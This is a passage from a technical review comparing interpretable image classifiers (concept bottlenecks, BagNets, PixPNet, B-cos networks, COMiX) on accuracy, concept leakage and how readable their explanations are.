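Yan and colleagues suggest that random phrases work because their vectors are nearly perpendicular. A weaker condition is enough, for much the same reason that a linear layer can make up for the wrong prototypes.

Let z be the image's vector, scaled to length 1, with d numbers. Let T be a table with one row for each phrase, containing the phrase's vector, also scaled to length 1. The list of concept scores is then

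s = T z

Suppose that T has full column rank, which means that at least d of the phrases have vectors pointing in independent directions. Then the scores determine the image's vector exactly:

z = (TᵀT)⁻¹ Tᵀ s

A linear probe with weights W and constants b computes W z + b. Substituting for z gives

W z + b = W (TᵀT)⁻¹ Tᵀ s + b

The right-hand side is a linear layer on the concept scores, so such a layer can reproduce any linear probe, whatever the phrases mean. Conversely, a layer with weights M on the scores computes M T z, so it is itself a linear probe with weights M T.

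For example, suppose the backbone represents each image with two numbers, and one image has z = (0.6, 0.8). A linear probe that computes the score for a cardinal as 6z₁ + 3z₂ gives this image 6.0. A head that uses either two sensible concepts or two absurd ones can reproduce that score.

| Phrase | Vector | Score for this image | Weight for "cardinal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red wings | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 2 |
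| hooked beak | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 5 |
| Tuesday | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 11 |
| teapot | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | −10 |

The first pair gives 2 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.96 = 6.0, and the second gives 11 × 0.80 − 10 × 0.28 = 6.0. Both pairs also agree with the probe on every other image. A user who saw only the first explanation might find it persuasive, but "Tuesday" and "teapot" could contribute as much as its words did.

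The equivalence fails when there are fewer phrases than dimensions. If the model kept only "red wings", the images (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) would both score 0.6, though the probe scores them 6.0 and 1.2. Sixty-four phrases can preserve at most 64 of CLIP's 512 directions, and random phrases are not chosen to preserve the ones that separate birds.

A concept head also loses information when its phrases resemble one another. Yan and colleagues made phrases by putting random colours before "wings", and these did worse than random words when many phrases were used. Vectors for "red wings" and "yellow wings" are nearly parallel, so a layer would need huge weights to use the small difference between them. The wing colours did better than random words when there were few phrases, because they described birds.

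A linear layer may not learn in training everything the algebra shows it can compute. Yan and colleagues' classifier trained directly on the image vectors reached 80.0% on cars, about 5 points higher than with either 512 descriptions of cars or 512 nonsense phrases. Because the loss was the same for both sets of phrases, it reflects the change of coordinates rather than the restriction to meaningful concepts.

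PCBM-ReD comes close to the linear probe partly because Gong and colleagues designed it to preserve the image's vector. Their method chooses phrases that together rebuild the vector with as little error as possible and rejects any phrase that adds no new direction. It then writes each image as a weighted sum of a few phrase vectors, discards the remainder, and trains a linear layer on the rebuilt vector. Without any training on class labels, CLIP averages 69.69% on the 11 datasets with its own vectors and 69.73% with the rebuilt ones, so the two would be expected to perform similarly after training too. Rebuilding the vector is harder than the algebra above assumes because the method limits the number of phrases per image. Repeating the procedure with a pool of random words would show whether good phrases help to meet that limit.

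### How a concept score carries other information

Extra information can also pass through a model with only two concepts and human labels. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing all images of 4s and 5s. The correct label for both concepts was therefore always "no", so a classifier that received only correct labels would be right half the time.

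The concept network was trained first, without odd or even labels. A second network, trained on its two probabilities, then told odd from even with 69% accuracy. The probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the concept network's boundary around 4s, so a 9 and a 1 can get different probabilities even though neither is a 4. This probability had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

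This is leakage, and it occurred under sequential training, which, unlike joint training, does not train the concept scores to help with the final task. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent quantities and asked whether at least two were positive. One jointly trained model had concepts for only the first two. The third quantity decides the answer when exactly one of the first two is positive, so a network given only the true values of those two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875. The joint model reached 0.999, and each of its two concept scores also predicted the sign of the third quantity, with an AUC of about 0.75.

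Using yes-or-no answers removes much of this leakage, but not all. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the answers to even a modest number of random yes-or-no questions about handwritten digits captured more of the data than they expected. Each question splits the images into two groups, and the combined answers locate an image fairly precisely. Making the concept scores uncorrelated did not stop leakage either, because uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other.

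They recommend using the gap between graded scores and yes-or-no answers to diagnose problems with the concept list. A large gap suggests that the concepts are irrelevant or too coarse for the task, and an expert may be able to propose better ones.

### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as what the scores ĉ reveal about the class y beyond what the true concepts c reveal:

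leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about the class. To estimate it, they train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then take each classifier's average negative log probability for the right class. If the first classifier always gives the right class a probability of 0.5, one bit of uncertainty remains. If adding the scores raises that probability to 0.8, 0.32 bits remain, so the leakage is 0.68 bits.

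Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. The estimates generally fell when the true leakage fell, but how steadily they fell depended on the type of classifier. Some estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be. The measure therefore seems better suited to comparing versions of a model than to confirming that a model has no leakage.

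The leakage measure also can't detect leakage on CUB if the majority-vote attributes identify every species. In that case H(y | c) is zero, so the leakage is zero by definition, even if the scores encode only the species.

A score-by-score definition avoids this. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines task leakage as the case where a concept's score carries more information about the class than the concept's true label does. A yes-or-no label can supply at most one bit, whereas identifying one of 200 equally common species takes about 7.6 bits. A score for "black wing" that supplies three bits about the species must therefore carry information beyond whether the wing is black. The paper separately defines inter-concept leakage, where one concept's score carries more information about a second concept than the first concept's true label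 does.

### Giving a model its own answers

These tests are hard to interpret on real datasets because nobody knows the true rule from concepts to classes. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated images of fictional robots and wrote the rule themselves. A robot's type depends on physical features such as the shape of its head and feet. A black-box network identified the type correctly 88% of the time.

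The concept models were trained on five sets of concepts. The first contained exactly the concepts in the rule. The second contained what annotators would list after seeing only some of the robots, including six of the ten kinds of foot. The other three came from automated methods: in one, CLIP labelled the second set; in another, a language model wrote its own concepts; and in the third, CLIP ranked single words. For the automated sets, the model was a label-free concept bottleneck. The table shows its accuracy before and after a perfect annotator corrected every concept it was uncertain about.

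| Concepts | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Those that annotators would list | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The annotators' list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

With the right concepts, the bottleneck loses 3.5 points against the black box on its own and gains 4 with help. With automated concepts, giving it true information lowers its accuracy. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each score with the model's own yes-or-no answer, counting anything above 0.5 as yes. This changed none of the answers, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount because the last layer had been relying on the exact scores. They saw the same drop on two real datasets.

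This test is easy to run on any trained concept model because it needs no concept labels. It works best when the developers also retrain the last layer on the yes-or-no answers. Without retraining, some of the drop in accuracy may occur only because the layer was not trained on inputs of exactly 0 or 1.

Their second task is a better test of concept heads. The models had to decide whether a completed Sudoku was valid, and the bottleneck did this using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The models could leave uncertain boards to a person but had to be 99% accurate on the rest. When the boards were clearly legible, the bottleneck could handle 80% of them by itself and the black box only 3%. Skirzyński and colleagues think the bottleneck benefits from learning the 27 checks separately from the rule that combines them. The bottleneck was also trained on labels for those checks,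 so a black box trained to predict the same labels as a side task would be a fairer comparison. But a board is valid exactly when it passes all 27 checks, so a model that learns them has much less left to work out.

### Limiting the number of concepts

The algebra suggests that random words will be less effective if each decision can use only a few of them. *VLG-CBM* (2024) formally analyzes random concept layers and proposes the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for a class. At an NEC of 5, a typical class score uses five of CLIP's 512 directions, and five random words will rarely give useful ones. Comparing two models at the same NEC also prevents one from scoring higher just because it has more concepts.

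A large vocabulary still gives some advantage when the number of phrases per class is limited. A developer who picks the best five phrases out of 10,000 may find useful directions by luck, so a random-word control needs a pool of the same size.

Concepts can also leak information about the class even if there are only five. *VLG-CBM* uses an object detector to mark which of the language model's concepts appear in each training image. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) finds that leakage remains because this annotation depends on the image's class. If the detector looks for "striped wing" only in photographs of species whose description mentions it, a network can predict the "striped wing" label by recognising those species. The 2026 paper uses a generalised version of NEC, the number of contributing concepts, and takes its concepts from a black-box model's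 features instead of from a language model.

Yan and colleagues tested how accurate a classifier could be with only a few concepts per photograph. They set the highest concept scores of each CUB photograph to 1 and the rest to 0, then trained a classifier on the result. Accuracy was 36.2% with 8 concepts per photograph, 44.4% with 16 and 49.0% with 32. Keeping the actual values of the highest scores changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The same backbone reached 67.6% with 512 graded scores, so much of its accuracy depends on small differences among hundreds of scores that no user would read. In one demonstration, changing a single score by 0.03 corrected a wrong prediction.

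### Thirty-two attributes for 200 birds

Yan and colleagues' main result is more favourable to concepts. They looked for a short list of phrases that would do nearly as well as the long one, and reached 60.3% accuracy on CUB with 32 phrases in total. Random sets of 32 phrases from the same pool gave 40.6%, and CLIP scores for the 312 attributes that CUB's designers chose gave 52.6%.

The method first learns 32 vectors that classify the training photographs well, with a penalty that keeps the vectors close to where CLIP places text. It then replaces each vector with the nearest phrase in the pool and trains a new linear layer on the scores. The full-rank argument can't explain the result, because 32 phrases preserve at most 32 of 512 directions.

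It is less clear how much the meaning of the phrases contributes. The search uses the species labels to find good directions and adds the words afterwards. Phrases that GPT-3 wrote for ImageNet's classes worked as well as phrases written for the birds in CUB (60.4% against 60.3%), though ImageNet includes many birds. A pool of 440 systematic combinations such as "red round wings" gave only 47.5%, even though every phrase described a bird. But with 8 phrases, asking GPT-3 for "useless" visual features lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 19.6%, so content matters to some extent. Running the search on a large pool of random phrases would separate the effect of meaning from the effect of having many directions to choose from.

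Some of the chosen phrases are also poor concepts. One is about a tail being shorter than that of "other pelican species", and another is about what male mallards look like. CUB contains pelicans and mallards, so these phrases partly name the classes they are supposed to explain. Others mention habits that a photograph may not show, such as scratching in leaf litter.

The choice of backbone affects accuracy more than any of this. With 32 phrases, accuracy on CUB rises from 56.1% with a CLIP ResNet-50 to 75.0% with ViT-L/14 and 82.6% with a still larger model. A linear probe on ViT-L/14 reached 84.5% in Gong and colleagues' comparison, so using a list short enough to read seems to lower accuracy by around 10 points on that backbone. The two papers trained their classifiers differently, so this is only a rough estimate.

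### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable. Developers rarely have a complete list of concepts, and a model restricted to a list that lacks a necessary concept, such as "scales" for a reptile classifier, can't be accurate. If people won't accept a large loss of accuracy, the missing information has to reach the last layer somehow.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when the extra information covers what the concepts leave out and the information about each concept stays in a part of the model that a user can change without disturbing the rest. To encourage this, the training loss includes an added term that penalises wrong class predictions after every listed concept has been set to its true value.

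The main test uses CUB with only 22 concepts. An independent bottleneck, which allows little leakage, reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed features reached 73.3% and responded better to corrections. Its concept scores were about as accurate as the independent model's, with average AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%.

Espinosa Zarlenga also checked whether the two models use concepts in the same way by comparing the five inputs with the largest weights in each model for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 shared by two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starts. Without the extra loss term, the overlap was only 2.0. This is good evidence that the training method keeps the named concepts important.

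Five hundred small weights can add up to more than five large ones, so large weights on concepts don't show that the concepts account for most of the prediction. The 25.7-point gain in accuracy must come mostly from the unnamed features or from extra information in the concept scores. Separate totals for the contributions of the 22 concepts and the 500 features would show the user how much of each prediction the concepts explain.

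Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. The second point seems too strong. A bottleneck without leakage uses only the listed concepts, so a user can retrace its prediction even when it picks the wrong species. With the leaky model, a user can confirm that 22 concepts are correct and still not know why the model chose one species over another.

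The robot experiments support part of the defence. When annotators had missed some kinds of foot, a model that passes extra image information alongside each concept was 85.8% accurate, against 77.6% for the plain bottleneck. After corrections, its lead narrowed to 87.6% against 85.7%, and it still didn't beat the black box. Leakage recovered only some of the accuracy lost to the missing concepts.

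A doctor could reasonably prefer the more accurate model and treat its concepts as a partial check. The developers would then need to report the accuracy of the concepts alone next to that of the full model, because the full model's predictions don't depend only on the concepts it shows. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiment, accuracy was 47.6% with the concepts alone and 73.3% with the full model.

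## Comparing with models whose feature extractor is also constrained

A hybrid constrains only its head, so its results don't indicate how much accuracy a model would lose if its features had to be readable. Some networks put the constraint inside the backbone instead. Comparing one of these with a conventional network of the same architecture gives an estimate of that loss.

If a constrained backbone also has an interpretable head, the total loss of accuracy splits into two parts:

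total loss = (plain network − constrained network) + (constrained network − constrained network with interpretable head)

Each name stands for that network's accuracy, and the first two networks have ordinary heads. The first bracket is the accuracy lost by constraining the features, and the second is the accuracy lost by using an interpretable head on those constrained features.

### BagNets

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) changed ResNet-50 so that each feature depends on only a small square of the image. They replaced most of the 3 by 3 convolutions, which mix each position with its neighbours, with 1 by 1 convolutions, which process each position separately. In the resulting models, called BagNets, each feature depends on a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224 by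 224 image.

A BagNet computes 2,048 features for each patch, and a linear layer turns them into a score for every class. The class score for the image is the average over all patches:

score(c) = average of w_c · f(patch)

An ordinary ResNet-50 ends with the same calculation, but each of its final features can depend on the whole photograph, so a map of its patch scores doesn't show where the evidence came from. A BagNet scores each patch independently, so its map shows the exact source of the evidence. For the same reason, a picture of five unconnected wheels would contain more evidence for "bicycle" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

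Brendel and Bethge trained the BagNets on ImageNet without pretraining, using the standard torchvision script. They report top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five highest scores. It was 87.6% with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches. They don't report a ResNet-50 trained alongside, but torchvision lists its original ResNet-50 at about 92.9%. By that comparison, constraining the features lowers top-5 accuracy by about 5 points with the larger patches and 12 with the smaller ones, though the learning rates may have differed. Even the 5-point loss means about 75% more errors, and the loss in top-1 accuracy is probably larger.

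Baniecki and Biecek list BagNets among the models whose developers claim accuracy on par with uninterpretable networks. That seems unfair to Brendel and Bethge, who recommend BagNets for uses where it is desirable to "trade a bit of accuracy for better interpretability".

ImageNet may also understate how much this constraint reduces accuracy. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs into textures that keep local patterns but not their overall arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, which means that much of the information it uses is local too. They found stronger interactions between distant parts of the image in deeper, more accurate networks. On a task where arrangement matters more, a BagNet should lose more accuracy than it does on ImageNet.

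### Prototypes with a limited view

PixPNet, the prototype network from *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, limits the receptive field, the area of the image that can influence a feature. In most earlier prototype networks, that area is the whole image. PixPNet uses a pretrained network only up to an intermediate layer, where the receptive fields are smaller. An algorithm then finds exactly which pixels each cell of the feature map can depend on, and the heat map assigns the cell's score to those pixels.

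The head is also simpler than ProtoPNet's. It adds up the similarities to a species' ten prototypes without learned weights, which cuts the number of items in a complete explanation from 4,000 to 10.

The developers cut three VGG networks at two depths, which gives a rough estimate of how much a smaller receptive field reduces accuracy. They started all the networks from ImageNet weights and trained them on full CUB photographs for 20 epochs. The table gives the average receptive field as a share of the image.

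| Backbone | Receptive field, earlier cut | Accuracy | Receptive field, later cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 9.7% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| VGG-16 | 15.7% | 76.4% | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-19 | 22.8% | 77.1% | 70.4% | 80.1% |

The earlier cut lowers accuracy by about 3 points on each backbone. On car models, it lowers VGG-16's accuracy from 84.9% to 80.1%. Some of this loss may come from the fewer layers rather than the smaller receptive field. Architecture also matters a great deal, since a ResNet-18 with a receptive field of 15.4% reached only 57.2% on CUB.

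PixPNet's best result, 81.8%, comes from a ResNeXt backbone with a receptive field of 100%. The paper counts this version among the models whose prototypes refer to parts of the image, but by its own argument each feature can depend on every pixel. This weakens the paper's claim to have kept accuracy, since the version with a receptive field of 9.7% is 6.4 points less accurate.

The paper includes no black-box model, so baselines have to come from other papers. The plain VGG-16 in Donnelly and colleagues' table reached 70.9% on full photographs, 5.5 points below the PixPNet that uses the earlier cut of VGG-16. Removing layers and shrinking the view are unlikely to improve a well-trained network that much, so most of this gain probably comes from the training recipe. Against the plain VGG-19 that Tan and colleagues trained (81.2%), PixPNet loses 1.1 points with the later cut and 4.1 with the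 earlier one. Tan and colleagues may have cropped their photographs, which would inflate those losses. Comparing PixPNet with an ordinary head on the full VGG-19, trained with the same recipe, would show the total loss. Training an ordinary head on the shortened network as well would separate the loss caused by shortening the backbone from the loss caused by the interpretable head.

### B-cos networks

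B-cos networks constrain how each layer computes, but don't limit how much of the image can affect its output. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) introduced the design for convolutional networks, and *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended it to newer architectures.

An ordinary unit multiplies its input x by a list of weights w and adds up the results. A B-cos unit scales the weights to length 1, written ŵ, and shrinks the output when the input points in a different direction from the weights:

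output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B − 1)

B is a number the developer chooses. Suppose B is 2, x is (3, 4) and ŵ is (1, 0). The product ŵ · x is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Multiplying x by the fixed weights (0.6, 0) would give the same result.

For any one image, each layer is therefore equivalent to a table of fixed weights, and multiplying the tables for all the layers gives a single one:

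class scores = W(x) x

Each class score is exactly the sum of contributions from the pixels. The convolutional versions have no bias terms (constants that a layer adds regardless of its input), so the pixel contributions account for the whole score.

Many conventional networks use ReLU, an operation that sets negative values to zero, and they also have an exact linear summary for each image (plus a constant if they use biases). Those summaries mean little to people, so having one isn't enough to make a network readable. In a B-cos network, a unit reaches its largest output only if its weights point in the same direction as its input, so training for high scores on the right class pushes the weights towards patterns in the images. The weights in W(x) for the predicted class tend to resemble the object when drawn as a colour picture.

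Böhle and colleagues trained B-cos versions of many networks on ImageNet from scratch. The table compares the top-1 accuracy of some of them with that of their conventional versions. For the convolutional networks, the conventional results are torchvision's published accuracies for a similar recipe. Böhle and colleagues trained the conventional vision transformers (ViT) themselves, with the same recipe as the B-cos versions.

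| Architecture | Epochs | B-cos accuracy | Feature cost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90 | 75.9% | 0.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 90 | 76.6% | 1.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 600 | 79.5% | 1.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 600 | 80.2% | 2.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 600 | 77.5% | 5.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 600 | 79.7% | 4.4 |
| ViT-Tiny | 90 | 60.0% | 10.3 |
| ViT-Base | 90 | 74.4% | 0.9 |
| ViT-Base with four convolutional layers in front | 90 | 77.1% | −0.3 |

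Across all eleven convolutional networks trained for 90 epochs, constraining the feature extractor lowers accuracy by an average of 1.1 points. The drop is larger with the longer training recipe, especially for ConvNeXt. Böhle and colleagues note that other researchers had carefully optimised that recipe for conventional ConvNeXts. They expect B-cos versions to improve with similar effort, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the table.

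They also compare the 90-epoch models with conventional networks trained without biases, and the gap mostly disappears or reverses. This seems to be the wrong baseline for a parity claim, because a developer who wants a black box can use biases. Some of these networks also look badly trained, since the reported differences imply 70.1% accuracy for the ResNet-101 without biases, below the 73.5% for the smaller ResNet-50.

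The larger transformers are better evidence for parity, since the B-cos and conventional versions were trained with the same recipe. However, the explanations of the B-cos transformers leave out the contribution of the positional embeddings, the learned numbers that tell the network where each patch lies. The conventional ViT-Base models are only 75.3% and 76.8% accurate, while torchvision's ResNet-50 reaches 80.9% with the longer recipe, so these results don't show that B-cos transformers could match the best black boxes.

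Böhle and colleagues isolated the constraint more cleanly in a smaller experiment, training one architecture with different values of B on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. As B rose from 1.25 to 2.5, the explanations became better at locating the right object, which is one measure of interpretability, but accuracy fell slightly, from 93.8% to 92.4%.

Training from scratch may account for part of the accuracy gap elsewhere. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to convert pretrained conventional networks into B-cos networks. The converted networks are reported to be as interpretable as B-cos networks trained from scratch and often more accurate, and to take much less computing to train. A converted version of CLIP also remained competitive at classifying images without task-specific training. If conversion recovers accuracy, the constraint itself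 lowers accuracy less than the table suggests.

### An interpretable head on B-cos features

*COMIX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, COMiX, that puts a head based on training cases on a B-cos backbone. The model first finds the training image with the most similar features overall and takes its class as a provisional label. It then selects a few features that carry the most information about that class. For each feature, it finds the training images with the closest values and counts their labels as votes. The user sees which region of each image produced the feature.

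They pretrained the B-cos transformer on ImageNet and then trained it on each target dataset. Their results give both terms of the split.

| Dataset | Plain ViT | B-cos ViT | COMiX | Feature cost | Head cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 79.6% | 79.2% | 74.1% | 0.4 | 5.1 |
| Cars | 90.7% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 4.2 | −0.3 |
| Pets | 90.3% | 89.3% | 87.7% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 93.1% | 91.2% | 0.2 | 1.9 |
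| CIFAR-100 | 78.6% | 76.1% | 76.4% | 2.5 | −0.3 |
| ImageNet | 78.9% | 77.8% | 74.3% | 1.1 | 3.5 |

Constraining the features lowers accuracy by an average of 1.6 points, and the interpretable head lowers it by 1.9, but both drops vary across datasets. The figures also need some caution because another table in the paper lists the plain transformer at 92.7% on cars, which would raise the drop from constraining the features on that dataset to 6.2 points.

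On birds, most of the accuracy that COMiX's head loses seems to come from keeping the explanation short. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares all the B-cos features together and predicts from the three closest training images, reached 79.0%. Classifying by similar cases therefore lost only 0.2 points, and COMiX's restriction to a few separate features probably accounts for most of the other 4.8. On ImageNet, by contrast, the nearest-neighbour classifier alone lost 2.6 of the 3.5 points that COMiX lost.

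The pattern is different with four convolutional backbones on CUB, where the plain networks average 78.4%, the B-cos networks 75.1% and COMiX 74.8%. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from the features. But Sivaprasad and colleagues copied the plain accuracies from Donnelly and colleagues, and better training would probably have raised them, widening the gap between the plain and B-cos networks. The original ProtoPNet averages 74.0% on ordinary versions of these backbones. COMiX thus matches an early hybrid without using an ordinary opaque backbone, but it does not match a well-tuned black box.

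### Whether hybrids avoid a real cost

B-cos networks give some support to the view that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. They lose about a point of accuracy on ImageNet, which many users would accept, and the larger transformers lose almost nothing. BagNets and the more constrained PixPNets are evidence against this view. Restricting each feature to a small patch lowers accuracy by several points, even on datasets where local evidence is very informative.

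The difference in accuracy probably reflects how much each design restricts the backbone. Unlike a BagNet feature, a B-cos feature can still combine information from the whole image in complicated ways. A hybrid on an ordinary backbone has neither restriction, so its parity may depend on avoiding a loss of accuracy that readable features would cause.

Comparing the published gaps directly can be misleading, though. On ImageNet with ConvNeXt-Tiny, OPAL scores 0.6 points below its baseline and the B-cos network scores 5.0 points below its own. Yet the B-cos network is more accurate than OPAL, at 77.5% against 76.1%. Its gap is larger because its baseline is torchvision's ConvNeXt-Tiny, which is more accurate than the retrained one used as OPAL's baseline. The training recipes differ, so these results don't show that B-cos features are better than OPAL's, but they do show that a hybrid can nearly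 match its baseline and still be less accurate than a model with a constrained backbone.

### How readable the constrained models are

If a model with a constrained feature extractor is still opaque, its accuracy is weak evidence of how much readable features reduce accuracy. Brendel and Bethge use "interpretability" only for the way a BagNet combines evidence from patches. The score for each patch still comes from a deep network with 2,048 unnamed features.

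Limiting the view does make those scores easier to investigate, because a person can look at everything that influenced a given score. Brendel and Bethge found that their networks often recognise a tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a green background, since anglers hold the fish up for the camera. A BagNet also mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because of the green cucumber in the picture, and the highest-scoring patches look like the edges of apples. The exact scores matter fairly little, since top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 points of the original for some thresholds when Brendel and Bethge used a threshold to convert each score to 0 or 1. A user could therefore read the prediction roughly as a count of votes.

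A small patch can still contain a cue that people don't notice. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which fit inside a 33-pixel patch. A BagNet trained on Hoffmann and colleagues' selectively compressed photographs could probably exploit the compression while its heat map highlighted ordinary parts of birds. PixPNet has the same weakness, since it limits the image region that can affect a score but not what the features encode.

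The B-cos summary is exact for one image, but it doesn't predict what the network would do with another. In the earlier example, the unit acted on (3, 4) as if its weights were (0.6, 0). Applied to (4, 3), those weights would give 2.4, but the unit's real output is 3.2 because the cosine has risen to 0.8 and changed the weights. Knowing how much each pixel contributed therefore doesn't let a user calculate what would happen if the bird's wing were a different colour. In a whole network, such changes occur across many layers.

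An exact summary can also be unhelpful. Some of Böhle and colleagues' networks learned to add a large positive score to every class from the edges of the image, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The explanations correctly highlighted the edges, but users could learn almost nothing from them about why the network chose one class over the others. Changing the training targets pushed the networks toward using positive evidence instead.

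B-cos explanations are much better at showing where the evidence lies. Böhle and colleagues arranged nine images of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive evidence for each class fell on the right image. For ResNet-50, the share was 90.2% with the B-cos explanation and about 27% with integrated gradients, a common post-hoc method, applied to the conventional network. The test used images that the networks classified correctly and confidently, so it may overstate how well the explanations work on harder ones. It also measures only location. Böhle and colleagues looked at the images that most activate one internal feature and described it as detecting red bird beaks, which is the same kind of label that people attach to prototypes.

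COMiX has the same problem. It matches images on one number per feature, and different patterns of pixels can add up to the same number. Sivaprasad and colleagues prove that identical explanations imply identical predictions, but only if every vote agrees with the provisional label. The model chooses that label by comparing all its features at once, a step the explanation doesn't show.
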